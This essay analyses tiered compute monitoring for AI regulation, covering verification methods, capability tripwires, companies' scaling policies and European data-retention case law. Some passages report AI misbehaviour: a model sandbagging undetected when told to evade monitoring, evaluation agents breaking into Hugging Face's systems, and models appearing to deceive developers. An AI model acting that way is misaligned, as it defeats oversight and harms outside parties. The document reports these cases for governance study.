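An audit of logs and code can answer questions that the signals leave open. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe a method called compute accounting. The operator keeps a registry of what every chip has done, and inspectors verify a share of it, in some cases by rerunning parts of the declared jobs in a data centre that both sides trust. They then add up the unverified chip-hours and multiply the total by 3,600, the number of seconds in an hour, and by the chip's peak speed per second. The result is the largest run that the operator could have hidden. If it is smaller than the forbidden size, the operator has shown that the unverified chip-hours could not contain a forbidden run, without having to explain every job.

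This measure reveals far more than any below it, including research methods and unreleased models. The developer risks losing trade secrets, and a cloud customer also risks losing the privacy of its code and data.

Two technical approaches could reduce what inspectors see. The first, proposed by Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, puts a device on every cable that connects a data centre to the outside world. The device turns the traffic into hashes, short codes that change completely if the data changes at all and that nobody can turn back into the data. Inspectors receive the hashes at once, but never the data itself. Later they can pick some hashes at random and require the operator to produce the matching data in a secure facility, which checks it without showing it to them. If the operator misreported one record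 in a thousand, a sample of 3,200 would have a 96% chance of revealing it, regardless of the total traffic. Cankaya and colleagues have not yet tested the device on real equipment.

The second approach is a cryptographic proof that a particular model produced a particular answer. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with pacing rules. A regulator could confirm which model a company was running for its customers without seeing the model. But a proof covers only the answers the company hands over, so it cannot show that the company was running nothing else.

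On-site inspection reveals the most. Inspectors compare serial numbers with a register, question staff and may stay on site to observe. Avellar and Grunewald rate the measure as established, highly effective and invasive, and recommend it only for high-risk cases because it takes so much labour. Inspectors can still be deceived. In a 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, US prosecutors allege that non-working replicas with false serial-number stickers were used in place of servers already smuggled to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should check credentials and make sure the equipment runs. Video inspection costs less but is easier to fake because AI can generate the footage.

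Continuous inspection would reveal more. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that inspectors audit the jobs using the most compute to check whether they serve capabilities research. Selecting jobs by size would limit the number of intrusions. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspection as deployable now, but it cites an auditing framework whose designers say its highest level, with short-notice visits and continuous monitoring for deception, is not yet feasible.

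At this end of the ranking, the measures that are ready tend to be the ones that reveal most, so a government that had to raise its monitoring next month would have to send inspectors. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet. Hashes, cryptographic proofs and meters inside the chip would all reveal less about a company, but they need years of work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and another four years before enough chips contain them.

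### Logs that must exist before the trigger

If an evaluation found that a released model gives real help with biological weapons, the government would want to know who had used the model heavily over the previous few months, and for what. If nobody had kept records of that use, an order issued after the evaluation could not create them.

Nearly every measure above the register has this problem in some form. An allocation disclosure needs a database that has been running for at least the period it describes. Kimpson's detector needs an honest recording of permitted work, which is harder to get once a company has something to hide. The hashing device needs the underlying data, and Cankaya and colleagues assume that the operator would store the full content of the traffic for as long as the agreement required. Their worst-case figures for a cluster of 200,000 chips (2,000 tokens, or fragments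 of text, per chip per second, with about 200 bytes of packaging around each) imply about 7 petabytes a day before compression. A customer who had paid for a service that keeps no data would no longer have one, even if no inspector ever asked for a record.

Requiring logs at the lowest tier intrudes on people whom nobody suspects, and under the European Court of Justice's case law, storing communications data is an interference even before anyone reads it. Without those logs, though, the higher tiers start with no record of earlier activity.

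A designer can reduce this tradeoff but not eliminate it. The lowest tier could require only records that providers already hold for billing, such as customer identities, chip types and hours, and exclude code and transcripts. Providers could keep these records under their own control and delete them after a fixed period. A shorter period would be less intrusive but leave less history to examine after a trigger. Installing sensors in advance with their output switched off would shorten the delay without collecting data, but Kimpson's baseline would still have to be recorded at some point.

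### Capability that compute records miss

The other weakness is that compute records are becoming a poorer guide to what a model can do. Some of the gains after training that Goemans and colleagues describe are harder to detect than others. Heavy use at run time can show up in usage totals. But fine-tuning, a further round of training on a narrower task, typically takes less than 1% of the compute of the original training, so it can easily stay below any threshold that would catch the first run.

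Better software around a model may leave no trace in compute records. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, which gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, became the first agent of its kind to find a previously unknown security flaw in real software. The gain came from the tools, and a record of chip-hours would look much the same without them. Restricted data is even harder to detect. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised datasets improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would have.

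Monitoring models as they run could recover some of this. *Beyond Training* finds that commercial technology already exists for 15 of 20 such measures. The ratings hold when the company running the model cooperates and the user has low to medium skill, and none of the 20 is adequate against a state that runs the model itself. These measures also involve inspecting individual requests, which affects users' privacy much more directly than recording a training run does. A regulator that wants compute records to keep up with capability is therefore pushed towards monitoring content, which belongs near the top of any ranking by intrusiveness.

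Compute records remain useful for identifying who could be doing something dangerous on a large scale. They are much weaker evidence that nobody is doing so, which matters when a government wants to lower the monitoring tier.

### An illustrative ladder of five tiers

The ladder below is illustrative, and no government or author has proposed it. It ranks the measures by what they reveal, and each tier includes the measures of the tiers below it.

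| Tier | Measures it adds | Whom it covers | What leaves the company, and who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: standing records | Register of large clusters; providers keep identity checks and usage totals for a fixed period | Cluster owners and large customers | The government sees the register; customer records stay with the provider |
| 1: reporting | Reports of customers' identities and usage totals | Customers above a set total | Names, chip-hours and estimated FLOP go to the regulator |
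| 2: disclosure | Compute allocation disclosures every two weeks | Frontier developers only | Percentages go to the regulator or the public; an independent auditor sees the logs |
| 3: classification | Workload classification from chip signals | Developers and customers above a set total | The regulator learns which large jobs are training runs |
| 4: inspection | Audit of logs and code; on-site or continuous inspection | Named companies or jobs | Inspectors see code, logs and premises |

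The order of Tiers 2 and 3 is debatable. An auditor reading a developer's logs learns far more about one company than a power sensor could reveal. Classification ranks higher here because it covers ordinary customers who have never trained a frontier model, and because its results can be tied to particular jobs. Someone more concerned about trade secrets than about the number of people affected could reasonably reverse the order.

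The top tiers cover fewer companies, so the most revealing measures apply to those the regulator has named for a reason. A real scheme would also have to set how much total computing power a customer must use to count as large, and how long providers keep records in Tier 0. Keeping records for less time protects more people but leaves Tier 4 inspectors with less evidence.

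## Choosing the capability triggers

A usable trigger specifies a capability, a test for it, the result that counts as reaching it, and the tier that follows. If the capability is guiding a non-expert through making a biological weapon, the test could give novices harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty and let half the novices use the model. The model would count as having the capability if the group using it succeeded at least twice as often, in a trial large enough to make chance an unlikely explanation. Customers running that model at large scale would then move from Tier 1 of the illustrative ladder to Tier 3. The doubling is only an example, but without some such figure, officials would be deciding what counts as reaching the capability after seeing the results.

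Company policies have tended to name a capability without defining exactly what counts as reaching it. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, quotes an early OpenAI threshold that covered models giving "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons to anyone with basic training. Two careful testers could disagree about whether the same results showed a meaningful improvement. Karnofsky thought this ambiguity did little harm as long as models failed even the easy tests.

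There is good reason not to write a particular test into a rule, though. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests named in advance because they could miss new risks or trigger too early, and because its most accurate tests kept changing. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still doesn't specify which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. A law could probably handle this by setting the capability and the required result, and letting the regulator update a published list of accepted tests.

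### Six tripwires and their tests

Karnofsky's sketch is a reasonable starting list. He looked for capabilities that might arrive fairly soon, that testers could measure, and that had a plausible route to harm. Each had to carry a real chance of losses above $100 billion or a substantial chance of losses above $10 billion. Precautions also had to be difficult, because if an easy precaution works, a company can take it now without a trigger. Likewise, a register of computing clusters can be permanent, and only intrusive monitoring needs a trigger.

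Karnofsky pairs each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest test that anyone could in principle run and use for a decision. A team can then design tests that are easier to run and that measure skills the limit eval requires. A model that fails those tests presumably lacks the capability. A model that passes the limit eval might still be harmless, but there would be no practical way to find out, so he would act as if the danger were real.

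| Tripwire capability | Limit eval |
|---|---|
| Advising a non-expert on making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon | Novices attempt safe laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, with and without the model |
| Helping moderately resourced states develop such weapons as well as a top team could in 2023 | People with some expertise use the model on safe tasks that normally need top specialists |
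| Raising such a state's cyber operations to the level of the best intelligence services | Cyber experts use the model to attack partners who have agreed to it |
| Greatly speeding up the discovery of valuable software flaws | Vulnerability researchers use the model, and testers measure their rate of discovery |
| Making professional persuasion much more cost-effective | Experts design an AI campaign, and a randomised trial compares it with traditional methods |
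| Doing the work of a top AI company's research teams at similar cost, or greatly speeding up AI progress | Models attempt real research tasks, and developers watch for faster progress overall |

The damage estimates behind the list are rough, and Karnofsky considers the two cyber tripwires among the weaker cases. The 2017 NotPetya attack cost an estimated $10 billion, while Covid-19 cost trillions.

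A regulator choosing triggers also has to ask whether monitoring compute would help. It mostly wouldn't for the first tripwire, because a novice asking for advice uses very little compute, so safeguards on the model itself would do more. Monitoring suits automated AI research much better. Karnofsky estimates that a model able to replace top researchers could amount to adding hundreds of thousands of them, and running that many copies would leave a large trace in any record of chip use. The cyber tripwires probably fall in between, because searching many systems for flaws takes a lot of compute, but a single break-in may not.

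### What 2026 models can do

By September 2026, developers' own documents put models at or near two of the six tripwires. The clearest case is the tripwire for discovering software flaws. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) places GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level of the company's cyber scale, the first model OpenAI has put there. A model reaches that level if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal. Astra built an attack that escaped a hardened browser's protections and ran commands on the underlying computer. OpenAI did not measure how much Astra would add to a state's cyber programme, so it is uncertain whether the model has reached the broader cyber tripwire.

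AI is close to the capability trigger for basic weapons advice. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, one model released with two sets of safeguards, concludes that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. Karnofsky's tripwire is stricter, requiring advice as good as a human expert's and a substantial chance of success.

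Anthropic judges, with some uncertainty, that the model cannot yet replace the rare specialists needed for novel weapons. It also finds the model well below Anthropic's human researchers at AI research. On a persuasion test, a version without safeguards scored in the range Anthropic associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called this result inconclusive because the test used simulated people and appeared saturated, meaning that it could no longer separate strong models from stronger ones.

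### Four kinds of evidence

Tests of a single dangerous capability are the easiest trigger to justify to the people under monitoring, because they tie the intrusion to a particular harm. But they quickly stop being informative. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which asks models to write attacks on known flaws. OpenAI suspected that the answers had leaked into the model's training data and had to build a new version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Other tests take too long. Anthropic (2026), announcing the third version of its policy, reported that it had supported an extensive laboratory trial on biological risk, but that stronger models exist by the time such studies finish.

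A general index, which combines many tests into one score, can detect progress in abilities that nobody thought to list, and it is harder to game than a single test. But no score on such an index corresponds to a particular danger. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research uses the pace of progress instead of a score. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation plausibly explains much of the doubling. Doubling means fitting two years' progress into one. If a normal year brings three times the compute and three times the algorithmic efficiency, a ninefold gain, a doubled year would bring an 81-fold gain.

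It is hard to work out what caused a change of pace. If AI tools greatly accelerated research while other factors, such as a shortage of chips, slowed it by the same amount, the overall pace would look normal. Anthropic decided in July that this would not cross its threshold, because the trend might continue, and it conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". That decision is awkward for a monitoring regime, since progress could jump as soon as the shortage ended.

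Using real incidents as triggers avoids arguments about whether a test reflects real-world conditions. After AI agents taking a cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks to strengthen its controls. After similar incidents came to light, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from very low to low. Incidents also show how models behave and whether safeguards work, which capability tests often do not. However, incidents trigger a response only after some harm has occurred, and a regulator learns of them only if someone notices and reports them. For biological weapons, waiting for an incident would mean acting far too late.

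Forecasts are the earliest trigger. Anthropic's research threshold applies if the company observes the doubling or expects it. Acting early matters for compute monitoring because the higher tiers depend on records that must already exist. But a forecast is much easier to dispute than a test result, and a regulator who wants more monitoring can nearly always find a forecast that supports it.

A sensible regime would probably use all four triggers for different purposes. It could use a rising index to choose which models to test, and a forecast to justify preparations that require little disclosure. Test results would then be grounds for moving whole groups of customers to a higher tier, while an incident would lead to inspections only at the company involved.

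### How companies' commitments have fared

Companies have been using a voluntary version of this approach since 2023. In December 2025, METR identified nine common elements across twelve companies' policies. All twelve companies describe safeguards for released models, some form of accountability and a process for updating the policy. Eleven cover the security of model weights. Nine set capability thresholds, nine say when they would halt a release, and nine say when they will run evaluations. Only eight say when they would halt development, and seven commit to drawing out a model's full abilities during tests.

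The thresholds also use different baselines. OpenAI measures the help a model gives a novice against the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI. It is important that these baselines are fixed. If testers compared each model with the best one already on the market, every release might add only a little, and the trigger might never fire however dangerous the models became. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted by METR, also requires companies that sign it to define at least one risk tier that their model has not yet reached, so the next trigger exists before anyone needs it.

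Anthropic's experience is the most instructive because it has published the most about what went wrong. Its policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, and in May 2025 it activated the third, ASL-3, for the first time, adding filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons and tightening security for model weights. Anthropic acted because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low, though it had not established that the model was dangerous. More than nine months later it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high, according to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) by Karnofsky, who had by then joined Anthropic and led the work on the new policy.

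OpenAI's precaution with Astra ended differently. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level. The company paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and 25 days later it confirmed the finding. The outcomes probably differed because testers can watch a model break into a browser but cannot ethically watch a novice release a pathogen. A monitoring tier raised as a precaution over biology could therefore stay in place for years without anyone confirming or refuting the reason for it.

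The third version of Anthropic's policy, released in February 2026, gave up the strongest promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had been a public commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The original policy included a commitment to pause if the safeguards weren't ready, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic no longer promises to follow the recommendations if its rivals don't. It would still delay development in some cases, for example if it had a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor would soon match it. It also publishes a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on its models' risks.

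Anthropic gave three reasons. Capability thresholds had turned out to be far more ambiguous than it expected, because no test could show whether models approaching a threshold had crossed it. The political climate had turned against regulation. And no company acting alone could meet the highest requirements, such as protecting model weights from the most capable state hackers.

Karnofsky's account adds a fourth, which matters most for a monitoring regime. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have forced Anthropic to pause or slow down, with little benefit to the public if its competitors carried on. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities, though he does not think the company made unreasonable calls. A conclusion that a model lacks a capability deserves less trust the more the opposite finding would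 hurt the people making the judgement. Extra reporting burdens a company much less than a pause does, so a monitoring trigger should distort judgement less, at least in the lower tiers. Letting inspectors read unreleased research would bring back much of the pressure.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Karnofsky replies that Anthropic had always kept the right to revise the policy, but accepts that it gave the impression of a firmer commitment. Both can be true, and together they make a fair case against relying on voluntary triggers.

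### Triggers that move

Critics of if-then commitments often say that developers redefine the triggers after passing them. Some safety advocates propose testing developers' good faith against the commitment a cautious person would have written in 2020, such as pausing if an AI system appeared to deceive its developers. Models have since done this or come close, so on this view companies should act as though they had made the promise. They should restrict a system that looks potentially dangerous even if they doubt that it has met the trigger.

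Anthropic's record partly supports the critics. In 2024 it downgraded its threshold for autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running, to a checkpoint that prompted more testing. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote in its log of policy changes that it was becoming harder to rule out that models had crossed the lower of its two research thresholds, which covered the automation of entry-level work. It published a new policy two weeks later, then revised its threshold for automated research in April and July and the one for novel weapons in May. The current version keeps only a research threshold like the higher one, and deals separately with the risk of sabotage by misaligned models.

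The reply is that the early thresholds were guesses. Anthropic concluded that the level of autonomous replication it first chose as a threshold did not justify the stricter safeguards. Keeping a bad trigger in a monitoring law would mean watching people for no good reason. The hypothetical 2020 commitment is also suspiciously convenient, because whoever imagines it chooses the milestones after seeing which ones models have passed.

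Still, the critics are right that a developer should not be able to change a trigger as its own model approaches it. A law could allow revisions but apply them only to models whose testing has not yet begun. It could also require a public explanation of why the old trigger was wrong, which would at least distinguish a correction from a loosening of oversight.

### Tests that miss a capability

A test measures what a model did on one occasion with one set of instructions, and a determined user may get more out of the model. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low, but outsiders could not verify this.

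A model might also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could sandbag without being detected when instructed to evade monitoring.

One response is to reverse the burden of proof. Since October 2024, Anthropic has asked for a positive case that a model is far enough from a threshold, instead of treating the model's failure on a capability test as reassurance. This protects against weak tests, but Anthropic's models already pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so developers may soon be unable to rule out dangerous capabilities in any leading model. Using this standard for the top tier of monitoring would then leave that tier permanently on. The standard suits lower tiers better, where an unnecessary trigger exposes only usage totals or allocation percentages.

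### Too late or too early

Evaluators may need months to demonstrate a capability that users can exploit on the day of release. If the regulator waited for that demonstration, it would collect only the lowest tier's records in the meantime. Karnofsky's limit evals shorten the delay because they require only a convincing substitute for a real weapon.

Acting on forecasts removes the delay, but also the protection that a demonstration gives customers. A customer under close monitoring can check and challenge a claim that a model passed a test. A forecast that a later model will pass is much weaker evidence, since someone could make it about almost any model line that is still improving. Karnofsky wrote in February that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the company's higher thresholds within two years. If a forecast like that were enough, the government could have imposed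 its most intrusive tier immediately.

Forecasts can still be useful if a rule requires them to be specific. The forecaster would have to name the capability, the date by which a model should have it, and the test result that would show the forecast was wrong. Monitoring based on the forecast would stay in the lower tiers and lapse on that date unless a test had confirmed the forecast. How long the forecast should last depends on the capability. Two months would have been ample for Astra's cyber skills, but Anthropic still had no answer after nine months of work on assessing biological weapons capability.

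## Testing each tier against the European Court of Justice's case law

Showing that a model is dangerous does not settle how much information a government may collect about the people and companies that rent chips. No court appears to have ruled on compute monitoring. But since 2014 the European Court of Justice, officially the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), has ruled on the similar question of when a state may make phone and internet companies store records about customers who are under no suspicion. The court decides this by ranking the state's aims in what is called the retention ladder.

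The records consist of traffic data, which show who contacted whom, when and for how long, and location data, which show where the device was. Neither includes what anyone said. An EU law of 2002, the ePrivacy Directive, requires communications providers to keep these data confidential and to erase or anonymise them once the data are no longer needed to carry a call or bill for it. Article 15(1) lets member states depart from this for a closed list of aims that includes national security, public security and fighting crime. A 2006 EU law required storage in every member state, but the Court struck it down in 2014. Challenges to French and Belgian storage laws then led to the ladder's main text, the CJEU's *La Quadrature du Net and others* (2020), named after a French digital rights group.

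The Court weighs how serious an intrusion is against how important its aim is (paragraph 131). Storing data is an intrusion even if nobody reads it, and reading it is a separate intrusion (paragraphs 115–116). Traffic and location data together can expose someone's habits, movements, friendships, health and politics. The Court considers such a profile no less sensitive than the content of the person's messages (paragraph 117). Any storage rule needs objective criteria that link the data to the aim (paragraph 133).

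### The ladder rung by rung

Civil identity data, such as a subscriber's name and address, are the least sensitive. They do not reveal when, where or with whom the subscriber communicated, so storing them is not a serious intrusion (paragraph 157). A state may require providers to keep them for all users, with no specific time limit, to fight crime of any kind (paragraph 159).

IP addresses, the numbers that identify an internet connection, are harder to classify. A connection's source address doesn't reveal whom the user contacted, and it may be the only way to find someone who commits a crime online (paragraphs 152 and 154). But it can help to reconstruct everything a person did on the internet. The Court therefore lets states require the storage of everyone's source addresses for no longer than strictly necessary, and only to combat serious crime, serious threats to public security or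 threats to national security (paragraphs 155–156).

The same aims can justify storing full traffic and location data for a targeted group (paragraphs 146–151). A state can define the group by person, such as people the authorities have identified as a threat on objective evidence, or by place, such as a high-crime district or an airport. Targeting by place covers everyone there, including people nobody suspects.

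A state can also combat serious crime or threats to national security by ordering expedited retention, a quick freeze of data that providers already hold and would otherwise delete (paragraphs 160–165). The freeze can cover data about people who aren't suspects, such as a victim's friends and colleagues, if the data might help explain the offence. The courts must be able to review the order.

A state can order general retention, which stores the traffic and location data of all users, only if it faces a serious threat to national security that is "genuine and present or foreseeable" (paragraph 137). The state needs solid grounds for believing that the threat exists. Each order must end after a foreseeable period, though the state can renew it if the threat continues (paragraph 138). A court or an independent body with binding powers must be able to check that the threat exists and that the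 safeguards are in place (paragraph 139).

The CJEU also ruled on two techniques that go beyond storage. In automated analysis, providers screen all users' data for patterns that the authorities have specified. The Court allows this only in response to the same kind of threat that justifies general retention, and with the same review (paragraphs 177–179). Because screening always produces some errors, a person must re-examine each match before the authorities act against anyone (paragraph 182). Real-time collection follows individuals as they move and communicate. In the French case, the Court allowed it only for people whom the authorities had a valid reason to suspect of involvement in terrorism. A court or independent body must approve it beforehand, except in urgent cases (paragraphs 188–189).

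Under purpose limitation, authorities may in principle use stored data only for the aim that justified storing them or for a more important one (paragraph 166). Police investigating a burglary therefore can't open records stored because of a threat to national security, but an intelligence service facing such a threat can open records that providers stored to help fight serious crime.

### Later cases and the state of the law

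The CJEU clarified the limits of the top tier in *G.D. v Commissioner of An Garda Síochána* (2022). G.D., who was serving a life sentence for murder in Ireland, challenged the law that had given police access to phone records. The European Commission argued that particularly serious crime should count as a threat to national security. The Court rejected this because crime is a general and permanent risk, while a threat to national security requires that sufficiently concrete circumstances have arisen (paragraphs 60–63). Denmark argued that police fighting serious crime should at least be allowed to use data already stored for national security. The Court rejected this too, because it would have made the ban on general data retention to fight serious crime pointless (paragraphs 96–100).

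The Court allowed more leeway on targeting. Authorities can choose an area by its average crime rate, even without specific signs that anyone there is planning a crime (paragraph 80). Legislatures can also devise other objective criteria, as long as they don't use them to bring back general retention (paragraph 83).

Two years later, the CJEU's *La Quadrature du Net and Others* (2024) loosened the rule on IP addresses. The case concerned Hadopi, a French agency that sent warnings to people caught sharing copyrighted works online. To identify them, Hadopi asked internet providers for the names behind IP addresses, several million times a year according to *CJEU saved the HADOPI* (2025) by EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups. Copyright infringement isn't serious crime, so the system looked unlawful under the 2020 judgment.

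The Court allowed it on condition that providers keep identity data, IP addresses and other records in "genuinely watertight separation", so that nobody can combine them into a profile while they are stored. An independent third party must regularly check the agency's system. When someone repeats the offence, officials need outside approval before linking the person to the titles of the works shared. In effect, a technical arrangement can now make an intrusion less serious, so a less important aim can justify it.

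Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court, would take this much further. The CJEU's *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026), a press release of 3 September, summarises his opinion on a Belgian law. He would let states store everyone's traffic and location data for any of the Directive's aims, if watertight separation prevented precise conclusions about private lives and storage was limited to what is strictly necessary. He would still find the Belgian law unlawful, partly because it lets providers decide which data to keep and extend the storage period themselves. His opinion doesn't bind the judges. In November, before they had ruled, Berthélémy and Lund (2026) urged them to reject it in *Advocate General rolls out the red carpet for Commission’s mass data retention*.

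The EU still has no data retention law to replace the one the Court struck down in 2014. The Commission planned to finish an impact assessment by March 2026 and suggested that a proposal might follow by the end of June. In July, the European Parliament's research service reported that the assessment was still unpublished and that a proposal now looked less certain (EPRS, 2026). But Agence Europe (2026) reported the same month that justice ministers supported data retention for law enforcement.

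Member states are writing some of these tiers into their own laws. A German government bill of 1 May, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Einführung einer IP-Adressspeicherung* (2026), combines storage of IP addresses with an order to preserve traffic data. The addresses would be stored for up to three months, according to eco, an internet industry association that has long opposed storing data without suspicion of a crime. Governments also want a future EU law to cover more kinds of company. TechRadar's *The EU prepares ground for wider data retention* (2025) lists cloud storage among the services they want covered, which would bring the duty to retain data close to compute providers.

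### How much the ladder limits

Critics argue that exceptions have largely undone the Court's 2016 ban on general retention for fighting crime. According to the commentary in Statewatch's *Bulk data interception/retention judgments of the CJEU*, the 2020 exception for national security implicitly overruled the earlier cases and turned that principle "into a mirage". Berthélémy and Lund report that general retention has become permanent in practice in France and Denmark. They also describe Belgium's geographically targeted retention as targeted only in name, because its criteria cover almost the whole country.

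The 2024 ruling drew similar complaints. La Quadrature du Net, which brought the case, says in *Surveillance and Hadopi* (2024) that the Court "considerably watered down" its earlier rulings. EDRi argues that because only serious intrusions need a court's approval beforehand, police have a perverse incentive to describe their requests as minor.

The opposite criticism is that the ladder is impractical. Kelly, in *GD judgment and privacy rights*, argues that the Court only appears to uphold privacy, because its suggested alternatives to general retention offer no real solution.

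The ladder has had effects, though. Belgium lost two retention laws after the Court's rulings, and in *G.D.* the Court rejected both the Commission's and Denmark's arguments. Governments have spent more than a decade trying to get the rules changed, which suggests that the rules constrain them. The ladder seems to limit what legislatures can openly write into law more than what happens under a renewable order or a broad definition of "targeted". A designer of compute tiers should expect the same weaknesses.

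### Applying the ladder to the five tiers

The Court's ladder doesn't bind compute monitoring directly, because the ePrivacy Directive covers services that mainly carry signals, and renting out chips is a different business. But in 2020 the Court applied the same reasoning to hosting companies under the EU's general data protection law. A European compute-monitoring law would probably face a similar test wherever its records identified people. The table gives one reading of how the illustrative compute tiers would fare, and no court has endorsed that reading.

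| Tier | Closest rung | Aim the state would have to show | Evidence it would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: standing records | Civil identity data | Fighting crime in general | That the records help to identify who controls large amounts of compute |
| 1: reporting | Targeted retention by place | Preventing serious threats to public security | That models become dangerous at about this scale of compute |
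| 2: disclosure | Targeted retention by person | Preventing serious threats to public security | Evaluations of the developer's own models |
| 3: classification | Automated analysis | Public security if it covers only large customers; national security if it covers everyone | A dangerous capability in a model that the customers could run |
| 4: inspection | Real-time collection | Preventing a specific grave harm | Grounds for suspecting the company, if inspection is continuous |

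**Tier 0.** In *G.D.*, the CJEU found that EU law does not stop a state from making shops check and register the identity of people who buy prepaid SIM cards (paragraph 72). Checking a customer's identity before renting out thousands of chips is much the same, and affects far fewer people.

Usage totals are harder to justify than identity data, which count as harmless partly because they don't show how long anyone communicated. A total of chip-hours does show how much a customer used. The Directive already lets telecoms providers keep billing data until the customer can no longer dispute the bill, so keeping totals for a similar period would add little. For longer storage, a provider could adopt the separation that the Court accepted in 2024, keeping totals under account numbers in one database and names in another, and joining them only when a total crossed a threshold. This protection would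 begin only after billing, since the provider has to join the two to send an invoice. The law would also have to specify which records to keep and for how long, instead of leaving this to providers as Belgium did.

**Tier 1.** The provider now discloses customers' names and compute totals, which is a separate intrusion and needs its own justification. The nearest comparison is an airport, where authorities may target everyone who passes through because of the kind of place it is. A cluster large enough for frontier models could be sensitive in the same way. The state would need general evidence, such as evaluations showing that models trained with about 10²⁶ FLOP can give serious help with weapons, but not evidence about any particular customer. It would have to revise the threshold as the evidence changed, as the Court expects states to do with targeted areas.

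Whether this is really targeting would depend on the threshold. About 53 A100 chips running at full speed for a week would reach the lowest threshold proposed for an international agreement, 10²² FLOP. A university laboratory could do that, so a rule with that threshold would resemble Belgium's nominally targeted areas.

**Tier 2.** Only frontier developers have to disclose how they allocate compute. They aren't suspects, but an evaluation of a developer's own model is objective evidence connecting that company to the danger. The published percentages would reveal almost nothing about any person. The auditor's log is the problem because the database Larsen and Dean propose would include most customers' transcripts. Every rung of the Court's ladder concerns records about communications, and none permits storing the content of everyone's messages. A design meant to survive in court would omit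 transcripts and give the auditor only the amount of text processed.

**Tier 3.** Like automated analysis, workload classification screens data for a pattern chosen by the authorities. The Court considered the French screening particularly serious because it covered everyone and could reveal what people read online (paragraph 174 of the 2020 judgment). Signals from a chip reveal much less, and Tier 3 covers only developers and large customers, so preventing a serious threat to public security might be enough to justify it. Extending classification to every rented chip would probably require a threat to national security. In either case, a person would have to check each flag before the customer suffered any consequence. Because Rahman and Tajdari's classifier raised false alarms, a regulator couldn't move a customer to Tier 4 on a flag alone.

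**Tier 4.** The Court reserves real-time collection for people under suspicion. For everyone else, it allows only access to past records, and only where objective evidence suggests that the records would help in a specific case. Under this distinction, auditors could read a lab's past logs if its model crossed a threshold, even if the lab had done nothing wrong. Continuous inspection would need grounds for suspecting the lab, such as undeclared chips or false reports, and a court or independent body would have to approve it first.

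Expedited retention (a "quick freeze") could reduce the records that Tier 0 requires providers to keep in advance. As soon as an evaluation suggested that a capability was close, a regulator could order providers to keep the records they already held. In *G.D.*, the CJEU allowed such orders from the first stage of an investigation (paragraph 91). An order can't recover deleted records, but it would cover the last billing period without requiring providers to store anything extra in advance.

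Purpose limitation would also apply between tiers. Tier 0 records could support a Tier 4 inquiry into biological weapons, but classifications collected because of that threat couldn't go to officials pursuing unpaid tax. Those officials would be tempted to use the records, which would show which companies were training models and how much they were spending. As Berthélémy and Lund recount, Szpunar stresses in his opinion that the rule leads providers to keep a separate set of data for each aim, which increases the risk of leaks and misuse. A regime with five tiers should therefore rely on as few distinct aims as it can.

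### Where the comparison strains

The Court's requirements of graded intrusion, time limits and independent review carry over to compute monitoring with little change. Its ranking of aims does not, because the Court ties the permitted level of intrusion to the aim of the surveillance, while a tiered compute regime ties it to the strength of the evidence. After *G.D.*, fighting serious crime cannot justify general retention of traffic and location data, however strong the evidence. A compute regime has roughly the same aim at every tier, preventing large-scale harm, and the tier rises as evidence of dangerous capability gets stronger.

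A legislature would have to specify which harms count as threats to national security. The Court's definition covers activities that could seriously destabilise a country's basic structures or directly threaten its population. Helping to make a pandemic pathogen would almost certainly qualify, but helping with fraud probably wouldn't, even if tests showed convincingly that a model could do it. Finding software flaws might qualify if the flaws were in power grids or hospitals.

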